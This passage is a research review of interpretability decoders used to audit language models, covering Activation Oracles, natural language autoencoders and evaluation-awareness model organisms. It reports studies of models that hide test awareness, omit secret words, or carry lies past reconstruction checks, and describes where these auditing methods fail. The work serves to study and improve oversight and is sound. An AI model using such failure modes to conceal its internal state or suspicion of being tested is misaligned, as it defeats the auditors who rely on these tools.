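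Bersia and Gaintseva examined the oracles' layers to find where the secret word is lost. Probes on a late layer identified the word far more often than the 20% expected from guessing, but the word often ranked poorly when the researchers applied the oracle's own unembedding to the same layer. The fine-tuned oracles ranked it increasingly badly in later layers, compared with the oracle trained on the original Qwen. The probes may have learned to recognise which copy of the model the activations came from, a problem the paper acknowledges for its probes on the target models. Stronger evidence comes from removing the oracle's trained changes from layers 18 to 23, which raised the probability of the missing word more than removing them from any other range.

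The 94% probably overstates how well oracles read hidden information. In some tests, the activations came from a reply that contained a hint, so an oracle could recover the hint and guess the word. But all three kinds of oracle had this advantage, so it can't explain the gap between them. The effect was smaller and less consistent for models trained to refuse. The study covers one base model and five words, and it will need repeating with others.

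For auditors, the result supports the practice of Karvonen and colleagues, who train each oracle only on the original model.

### A marker for a model's suspicion of being tested

PersonaQA and Taboo plant fixed facts in a model. Evaluation awareness is harder to plant because a model may suspect a test in one conversation and not in the next. A model's statements are also a poor guide to whether it suspects a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute figures on two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

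The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to add "§" to its answers whenever it believes it is being tested. They fine-tuned it on about 164,000 fictional documents describing a made-up company's X100 models, which behave this way, and then used a system prompt to tell Qwen that it is an X100. At first, Qwen reasoned at length about whether it was in a test and whether to add the symbol. The researchers had another model edit these passages out of the reasoning, then trained Qwen to prefer the edited versions. The resulting model still adds the symbol but rarely discusses tests in its reasoning.

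The symbol is only useful as a label if it follows what the model believes. Donnelly and colleagues measured how often it appeared when they changed what the system prompt said:

| Prompts | No mention of a test | Told it is a test | Told it is not a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam-style questions | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
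| WildChat, real conversations | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The symbol clearly responds to the idea of a test, but when the model isn't told that it is being tested, the symbol mostly appears on prompts that look like exam questions. It tended to appear where the original Qwen remarked on a test question, but slightly less often than average where the original Qwen suspected that someone was probing its behaviour. In a set of blackmail-style scenarios, it almost never appeared, even when the system prompt announced a test. The symbol is therefore better suited to detecting exams than to detecting the kind of suspicion that worries safety researchers.

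The researchers tested an Activation Oracle by giving it single activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the model. They asked, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" and compared the scores the oracle assigned to the two answers. Language models often favour an option because of where it appears in the question, so the researchers asked the question in both orders and also averaged the two results. They did this with and without forcing the answer to begin with one of the two words, which gave 18 ways of scoring the oracle.

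They compared the oracle with linear probes and with the Jacobian Lens, a relative of the logit lens that estimates how an activation will affect the model's later output. All three methods came from the original Qwen, so none had learned what the symbol meant. The table gives the AUC for predicting whether the symbol would appear, using activations from just before the model started reasoning and the best version of each method:

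| Prompts | Activation Oracle | Probe | Jacobian Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.562 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| BBH | 0.716 | 0.850 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.702 | 0.512 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.517 | 0.527 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.632 | 0.661 | 0.717 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so none of the methods is reliable. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best versions using the same prompts that produced the scores.

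Donnelly and colleagues also repeated the test using an ordinary Qwen, without the oracle's training, to interpret the activation. Scored the same way, it had a median AUC of 0.362. A score below 0.5 means the ranking is backwards, and reversing it would give 0.638, slightly above the trained oracle's score. With its best scoring method, the ordinary Qwen reached 0.580 without reversal. They conclude that the oracle's training adds at most a little information.

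Text inversion may explain some of the successes. Every BBH prompt in the test began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. A decoder that recovered the opening word could therefore appear to detect suspicion very well. The failures are also ambiguous, because the model may only recognise a test once it has started reasoning, in which case the earlier activation wouldn't show it.

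### Natural language autoencoders that start from false labels

A natural language autoencoder's descriptions do carry information from the activation, or the reconstructor couldn't use them, but a reader may still learn nothing true from them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites a warm start on implausible descriptions, which comes from a set of experiments on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers altered the labels that Claude writes for the warm start and measured what survived reconstruction training.

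First they added a sentence to every label saying that Carthage must be destroyed. After the warm start, the verbalizer ended its descriptions with this sentence, but it stopped doing so within the first 100 steps of reconstruction training. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the labels, for example by comparing a list of shops to the city's trading networks. Carthage appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200.

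The last experiment told Claude to make every statement about the text false. Reconstruction suffered at first, with an FVE of 0.33 after this warm start, compared with 0.61 after a normal one. By the end of training the gap had nearly closed, but the descriptions had hardly become more accurate:

| Labels for the warm start | Final FVE | True claims after the warm start | True claims at the end |
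|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

"True" here means true of the text, in the judgment of a Claude model.

Reconstruction training removes a remark about Carthage because it takes up space and is the same for every activation, but a false claim that varies with the activation can still help the reconstructor. The descriptions were also partly accurate, because Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to lie. An NLA that started from only the part of the label about the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67, so that part may account for most of the reconstruction quality.

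The decline from 21% to 7.6% with normal labels agrees with Lek and colleagues' finding that confabulation grows during training. The experiments used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, and Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 makes far fewer false claims. The results still show that a high FVE isn't evidence that the words are true.

### Controls for a sound test

The Ahmed Hassan example can be extended to show what each control detects. Suppose the target has learned that Ahmed likes jollof rice and that Maria Silva likes ramen, while the original model would guess koshari and feijoada from their names. Three kinds of decoder would answer as follows:

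| Activations the decoder receives | Reads the target's knowledge | Recovers the name and guesses | Ignores the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed's, from the fine-tuned model | Jollof rice | Koshari | Pizza |
| Maria's, from the fine-tuned model | Ramen | Feijoada | Pizza |
| Ahmed's, from the original model | Koshari | Koshari | Pizza |
| None | No answer | No answer | Pizza |

Two controls expose a decoder that ignores the activations. One shuffles them, so that a question about Ahmed is paired with activations from text about Maria, and the other leaves them out. Neither detects text inversion, in which the decoder recovers the input text from the activations and guesses from that, because Maria's activations also carry her name. Detecting text inversion requires planting a fact in the model that contradicts the obvious guess, then comparing the decoder's answers with those it gives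 for activations from a model that never learned the fact.

Planting facts requires fine-tuning, which may make a model unusually easy to read. Li and colleagues suggest using prompts to which the target and the decoder already give different answers, and checking whether the decoder switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations. They also suggest using facts more recent than the decoder's training data, if the target's data is more recent.

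A text-only baseline is easier to run and works with any benchmark. It should receive everything the target received, including the system prompt, and be about as capable as the decoder. If the baseline scores as well as the decoder, the benchmark isn't measuring anything beyond what can be inferred from the text.

When a decoder fails, a probe can help show whether the activation contained the information. The probe has to be tested on people, words or models it wasn't trained on, or it may only recognise the source of the activation. The Taboo results suggest also trying a second decoder trained on a different version of the target, because a single decoder may have learned to leave out the information being tested for.

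Finally, the questions need to vary. A decoder that tends to answer "no" will look accurate if most of the correct answers are "no", so a test should ask both whether Ahmed's favourite food is jollof rice and whether it is something else. It should also include both open and yes-or-no questions, since the PersonaQA models could recall the same facts in one form but barely in the other. For questions with two options, the test should present the options in both orders and report the result for each, because an average can hide a decoder that always picks the first option.

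## Whether prediction is a better teacher than imitation

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 treated some users who wrote in English as native Russian speakers. A labeller who saw only those users' messages would have had little reason to mention Russian. A decoder trained to imitate this labeller loses reward whenever it mentions Russian, even if the target model represents the user as a Russian speaker. A decoder can gain reward by mentioning Russian if it is instead trained to predict the model's reply, or to describe the activation well enough for a second network to rebuild it.

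The case for predictive training generalises from examples like this:

1. A decoder can match a label written from the text without reporting anything that the labeller didn't know.
2. Researchers can check a prediction about the target model against the target model itself.
3. Predictive training therefore penalises descriptions that depart from what the target model holds, and imitation training does not.

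*Predictive Concept Decoders* relies on this reasoning when it proposes behaviour prediction as a training objective, because predictions "can be verified against actual model behavior". The main weakness of the argument is its further assumption that a decoder can predict well only by describing the information the target model holds.

### What a label can teach

The claim about labels is well supported, and the problem can be worse than the claim implies. Imitation can penalize a true report as well as fail to reward one, which is probably why Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles learned not to mention a secret word that their labels left out.

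Still, a decoder whose labels require only the labeller's knowledge isn't necessarily limited to that knowledge. To reproduce the labels, it has to learn to extract information from activations, and this skill sometimes extends to information that no labeller had. The Activation Oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35% of the shuffled PersonaQA facts right, although they were in neither its prompt nor its weights.

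Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the more practical objection that researchers can write labels only where they already know something about what an activation contains, which keeps the training data narrow. Rebuilding an activation requires no such knowledge, so an NLA can train on activations from any text. This advantage would remain even if an NLA's descriptions were no more truthful than an oracle's answers.

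### Scoring the prediction or scoring the words

Researchers can check predictions against the target model more closely in some systems than in others. An explainer of patching experiments predicts, for example, that "the most likely output would change to Italy", and the experiment shows whether it is right. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, most of the training compares predictions with web text that the target model did not write, so the score does not measure whether they match the target model's own output.

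An NLA's reward is based on the distance between the target model's activation and a vector that the reconstructor produces from the description, because a sentence can't be compared with an activation directly. The reward therefore depends on the reconstructor's vector, which may not reflect what a person would understand from the description. The reward is also a single number for a description of up to about 500 tokens, so it doesn't show which claims are right and which are wrong.

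The training text matters too. About 95% of the text for the Claude NLAs resembled web pages, and the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models. The target model produced the activations while reading text it hadn't written, so these NLAs got little training on the situation auditors care about most, in which a model is deciding what to do next.

The more open-ended a description is, the less strictly researchers can check it. They can score a patch explainer's answers exactly, because each one answers a narrow question. An NLA can mention things nobody thought to ask about, so there is no correct answer to compare them with.

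### Good predictions from the wrong source

A decoder can predict well by recovering the input and working out the answer itself. This is how the human simulator in the SmartVault example does as well as the direct translator. When the decoder is a copy of the target model, it can simulate the target. Qwen3-8B predicted the results of patches on itself almost as well without the patched activation as with it. The loss does not penalise this, because the predictions are correct.

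Bazzani and Mossing measured how much an NLA could gain by copying the source text. They gave a verbalizer the activations from 12 consecutive tokens and trained it to describe the last one. The longest run it shared with the source text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. They also trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, while the full NLA reached about 0.8. Most of the reward was therefore available to a verbalizer that only copied. They saw no serious harm in their test scores, but their result shows that the reward does little to distinguish describing a model's state from quoting its input.

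Another of their experiments is more favourable to NLAs. They chose facts that might help a model predict text but that it isn't trained to report: the age group of a blog's author, when a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They asked Qwen3-8B about these facts with 32 prompts. For almost every prompt, Qwen was more accurate when it read an NLA's descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the document itself. The descriptions seem to contain inferences that Qwen makes but can't report when asked.

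Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the descriptions didn't reveal anything a better reader would have missed. The verbalizer, a trained copy of Qwen, might also have recovered phrases from the text and drawn the inference itself. Even so, this is some of the better evidence that reconstruction training brings out information that is hard to get by asking the target model.

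A decoder can also predict behaviour correctly while misdescribing the state behind it. Suppose a state in the model tracks how artificial a prompt looks, and the decoder describes it as a belief that the conversation is a test. The description will usually predict the model's behaviour correctly, because tests tend to look artificial. Šekrst and Geld make this objection to the measure of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. The measure rises on tests and falls when the prompts become more realistic, but so would a measure of benchmark formatting. In their view, these experiments show that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but not whether that state is a belief.

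Bazzani and Mossing built a test that separates a cause from a correlate by checking what the model would have done otherwise. Qwen reads 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the right option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If Qwen picks that wrong option, it may have followed the square or made a mistake it would have made anyway, and removing the square shows which. A judge then tries to tell the two cases apart from the NLA's description of the activation at the last square.

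Scores on this test rose during the first 100 steps of training and then stayed flat for 400 more, while reconstruction kept improving. Changes to the NLA's design didn't help either. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may hold little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. They cite Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, who found that several tools for reading activations, including NLAs, predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than a method that used only the transcript. If Bazzani and Mossing are right, better training on the same activations won't help much with this kind of question.

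### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue in an October 2026 paper that reconstruction has a more basic limit. A reconstructor only needs a description that identifies a state, which means picking it out from other states. The description doesn't have to explain the state by giving its role in the model's behaviour.

The description of the apologetic state links it to words like "sorry" and then calls it the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor can work out roughly which vector to produce from those words alone. If the claim about softening bad news doesn't improve the reconstruction, an NLA would get the same reward for leaving it out, or for replacing it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

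In practice, the extra words will usually change the reconstruction a little. Šekrst and Geld reply that training then rewards the verbalizer for how its words change the vector, not for whether they are true. A false explanation does as well as a true one if its wording produces a vector just as close to the original.

This argument relies on an idealised case and addresses what the reward permits. It doesn't show how often real NLAs add claims that make no difference. Two experiments give some idea of how often this happens, though both concern claims about the input text.

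*Train the Model, Not the Reader* tests a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing one specific claim at a time with a false one. The change noticeably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound, because in a control test the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, while hiding their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstructor apparently relies on the general subject. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the general subject. The verbalizer may be inventing details largely because the activation doesn't contain them, and the reward doesn't train it to leave them out.

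*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests whether a reconstructor can choose between rival descriptions. It feeds each description to the reconstructor and picks the one whose reconstruction is closest to the real activation. This favours the NLA because a human reader never has the real activation to compare against.

| Rival to the NLA's own description | How often the NLA's own description wins |
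|---|---|
| Description of another conversation's activation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| Same description with one claim made false | 60.2% |
| Same description with one word swapped mechanically | 48% to 51% |

In one case, the false version changed only "trademark" to "copyright". Changes like this increased the reconstruction's error by an average of 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much, so the reconstructor is far more sensitive to changes in wording than to changes in fact.

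The 60.2% comes from only 35 conversations, and its margin of error includes 50%. The comparison also assumes that the NLA's own description is true, but Lek and colleagues found most of the claims from a released NLA for the same target model to be false or unsupported. If a claim was already false, replacing it with another false claim shouldn't affect the reconstruction much, which would push the result towards 50%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the reward is insensitive to small changes than that it is insensitive to truth.

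The reward can favour false wording. In synthetic experiments where every fact was known, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* found that the verbalizer and reconstructor came to use false phrases to pass real information between them. This happened in all five runs with standard training. A separately trained reconstructor mostly failed to use these phrases. The released NLA in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* shows little sign of such a code, since rewriting its descriptions with an outside model typically did very little damage.

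Neither paper tests a claim like "the model is deciding to soften bad news". A reward that barely changes when the decoder names the wrong area of law seems unlikely to change much when it names the wrong motive. But a motive might account for more of an activation than a detail of the input does, so getting it wrong might lower the reward more.

### What the steering experiments add

The best evidence against Šekrst and Geld comes from editing descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations. Steering the model with an edit that replaced "reward" with "penalty" led it to give more odd numbers, which should not have happened if the word "reward" reflected nothing in the activations.

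Šekrst and Geld accept that the word matters to the reconstruction because, they say, "reward" and "penalty" pick out different regions of activation space and the reconstructor maps each word to its region. This shows that the word refers to a state. To learn what the state does, the researchers had to intervene by steering the model and observing its answers, which is not part of the NLA's training. A misleading word that the reconstructor mapped to the same region would have received the same training reward.

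They also question whether the state is a belief. The steering vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may have responded much as it would if the prompt said even numbers would be penalized. The same steering might work whether the original state was a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency to give a certain kind of answer.

They are right that the evidence comes from the intervention, but their concession is more important than they acknowledge. At least some words that describe a state's role affect the reconstruction, and the reconstructor turns them into directions that change behaviour roughly as the words would suggest, even though reconstruction training didn't directly reward it for doing so.

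The two sides also disagree about how to read the claim-deletion test, in which true claims mattered most to reconstruction and unrelated false claims mattered least. Šekrst and Geld think this order fits a measure of proximity, because a measure of truth should treat all false claims alike. Their argument isn't quite fair, because a related false claim, such as one that names the wrong Joseon king, is usually partly true. The rate of false claims stayed flat during training, which is better evidence for their view.

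### Unprompted descriptions and prompted answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trust NLAs more than oracles because an NLA receives no question that could suggest an answer.

The researchers saw this problem in their own question-answering decoders. After a user asked an assistant how to bypass an electronic lock, the researchers asked the decoder why the assistant had answered as it did. The decoder invented an explanation, saying that "C4YOURSELF" was a name chosen to be memorable. The researchers found such inventions harder to recognise than an NLA's because the answer fits the question.

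They also suggest that a verbalizer may be honest where the target model would lie, because it is rewarded for encoding the activation fully. Šekrst and Geld answer that an encoding can fully identify a state but may still be wrong about what the state does. They compare this error to psychology experiments in which people sincerely gave wrong reasons for their choices. In one, researchers secretly replaced photographs that participants had chosen with ones they had rejected, and many participants explained why they had preferred the face they were now holding.

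The point about cues is good, but it has little to do with prediction. A decoder trained only to imitate summaries would also write without being asked a question, and an NLA after its warm start is such a decoder. NLAs are not free of cues either, since their warm-start labels train the verbalizer to present its output as an account of a model's thoughts.

### Starting question-answering decoders from NLAs and PastLens

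The closest thing to a direct comparison of the two teachers is the experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of Opus 4.6 on LatentQA's questions. The versions differed only in what they had learned to do with activations beforehand:

| Starting point | Earlier training | Result on the question-answering tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Opus 4.6 | None | Worse than every NLA start |
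| NLA after the warm start | Write Claude's summaries | Sometimes better than later NLA checkpoints |
| NLA after reconstruction training | Write Claude's summaries, then help to rebuild the activation | No steady gain from more training |
| PastLens | Write out the 1 to 50 tokens before the activation | Often about as good as the NLA starts, for less compute |

PastLens is the context prediction task that Karvonen and colleagues also used for Activation Oracles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several versions on between 16,000 and 3 million sequences. More training data didn't always help here either. On the test about misleading hints, the versions trained on 2 million and 3 million sequences produced attempts to reconstruct the preceding text instead of answering the question.

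The second and third rows of the table are the most relevant because they differ mainly in reconstruction training. The later checkpoints were not clearly ahead, as they should have been if a predictive reward taught decoders to interpret activations much better than imitation does.

But the experiment can't settle the matter. Rewording a question moved scores by about 10% in either direction. For example, "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" ask for the same information but led to different scores. Small differences between checkpoints may therefore mean nothing. The final stage was also imitation for every decoder, and it may have overwritten some of what the decoders learned from reconstruction. The tests also mostly measure how well a decoder recovers text, which is what PastLens trains for.

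Other comparisons give mixed results. Choi and colleagues got only slightly different readings from decoders trained on LatentQA's labels and decoders trained on labels from the target's behaviour, though the behavioural labels helped more with steering. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, questions about what the target went on to write worked better than LatentQA's, but they were also harder and better designed. The matched LatentQA comparison in *Predictive Concept Decoders* doesn't test prediction against imitation, because both decoders had the same training data and only one had the narrow channel.

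A cleaner experiment would train two identical decoders on the same activations and questions, one with answers written by an outside reader and the other with answers measured from the target model. It would then test them only on prompts where the two kinds of answer differ, such as English messages for which the model represents the user as Russian.

### Systems with more than one teacher

Most of the systems combine imitation with prediction, so it is hard to attribute their results to either one. NLAs are the clearest case, because the penalty for drifting pulls the verbalizer back towards its imitation of Claude throughout reconstruction training.

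Šekrst and Geld are especially concerned about words like "believes" and "decides". A verbalizer is a language model that learned how AI systems talk about themselves before it saw any activations, and another language model wrote the summaries used to warm-start it. Such words in a description may therefore reflect that training more than the activation. Reconstruction training removed the constant remark about Carthage, but it is less likely to remove a habit of speech that varies with the activation.

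Bazzani and Mossing train first on labels from Claude Sonnet 4.6, then for 500 steps on reconstruction, and finally for 50 steps in which a judge's accuracy score contributes about half of the variation in the reward. The descriptions became only slightly vaguer in the last stage, with the vagueness score rising from 3.2 to 3.6.

This last stage counts against the view that prediction makes decoders truthful. After 500 steps of reconstruction training, the decoder still made many false claims, and 50 steps of training with an outside reader removed a good share of them. But that reader checked only claims about the text, so claims about the model's inner state are no better supported than before.

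Fraser-Taliente and colleagues would like to train one verbalizer on many tasks at once, such as answering questions, inferring facts about users, predicting the results of patching experiments, and reconstruction. Patching experiments would be a useful addition because they measure what a state does, so the verbalizer would get some reward for describing a state's role correctly.

The table compares the training targets of the main systems:

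| System | Training target | What the target checks | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes and SelfIE | None | Nothing | Every claim |
| LatentQA | Answers that o1 wrote from an instruction and a dialogue | Agreement with o1's reading of the text | Whether the target model was going to follow the instruction |
| Activation Oracles | LatentQA's answers, known properties of texts, and neighbouring tokens | Recovery of facts about the text | What the target model holds beyond the text |
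| Decoders of beliefs about users | Assumptions shown in the target's replies, if they fit the system prompt | Agreement with the target's behaviour | Whether the answer came from the target's belief or from the user's words |
| Explainers of features | Existing descriptions of each feature | Agreement with those descriptions | The feature's role in behaviour |
| Explainers of patches and hints | The target's measured output | One specific prediction | Why the output changed, and any question without an experiment |
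| Predictive Concept Decoders | Upcoming web text, then beliefs about users | How well a short list of concepts predicts the page, then agreement with the target's behaviour | Where the target differs from the page, and the reasons given in answers |
| NLAs | Claude's summaries, then the activation | Whether a second network can rebuild the activation | The truth of each claim, and the role of the state |
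| NLAs with an accuracy reward | The same, plus a judge's score | Also the truth of claims about the text | Claims about the model's inner state |

### Checks that the decoder did not train on

Šekrst and Geld propose a way to test some of what NLA training leaves unchecked. An auditor changes the part of a description that explains the state and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction stays the same, the reward never supported that part, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, the auditor can steer the target model with the difference and check whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. They would also report claims that identify and claims that explain in separate fields, and give the rate of false claims about the text as a minimum estimate of the error rate for all other claims.

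The test should take little extra work, since it uses an existing reconstructor, but it requires some behaviour to observe. Šekrst and Geld point out that the advice to confirm NLA findings by other methods works best for ordinary behaviour, where other methods are available. If a model hides a goal, there may be nothing to compare the description with.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* explored a different solution, first rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The score went up, but a separate check of individual claims showed no improvement. The verbalizer had mostly rearranged its sentences so that the scoring method counted them differently.

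The paper then trains the target model instead of the decoder. During training, small linear classifiers, called probes, predict chosen facts from the target's activations, and the target learns to keep those facts easy to read. Researchers can later check a decoder's claims against a newly fitted probe. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, the new probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. When an adversary rewrote descriptions to lie while keeping the reconstruction score high, it avoided about 87% of the penalty for lying. The probe still caught the lies with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than guessing.

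The verbalizer itself improved less, and stated the chosen facts correctly only 44% to 46% of the time. The method also covers only facts that developers choose before they train the target model, so auditors can't use it to check suspicions they form later.
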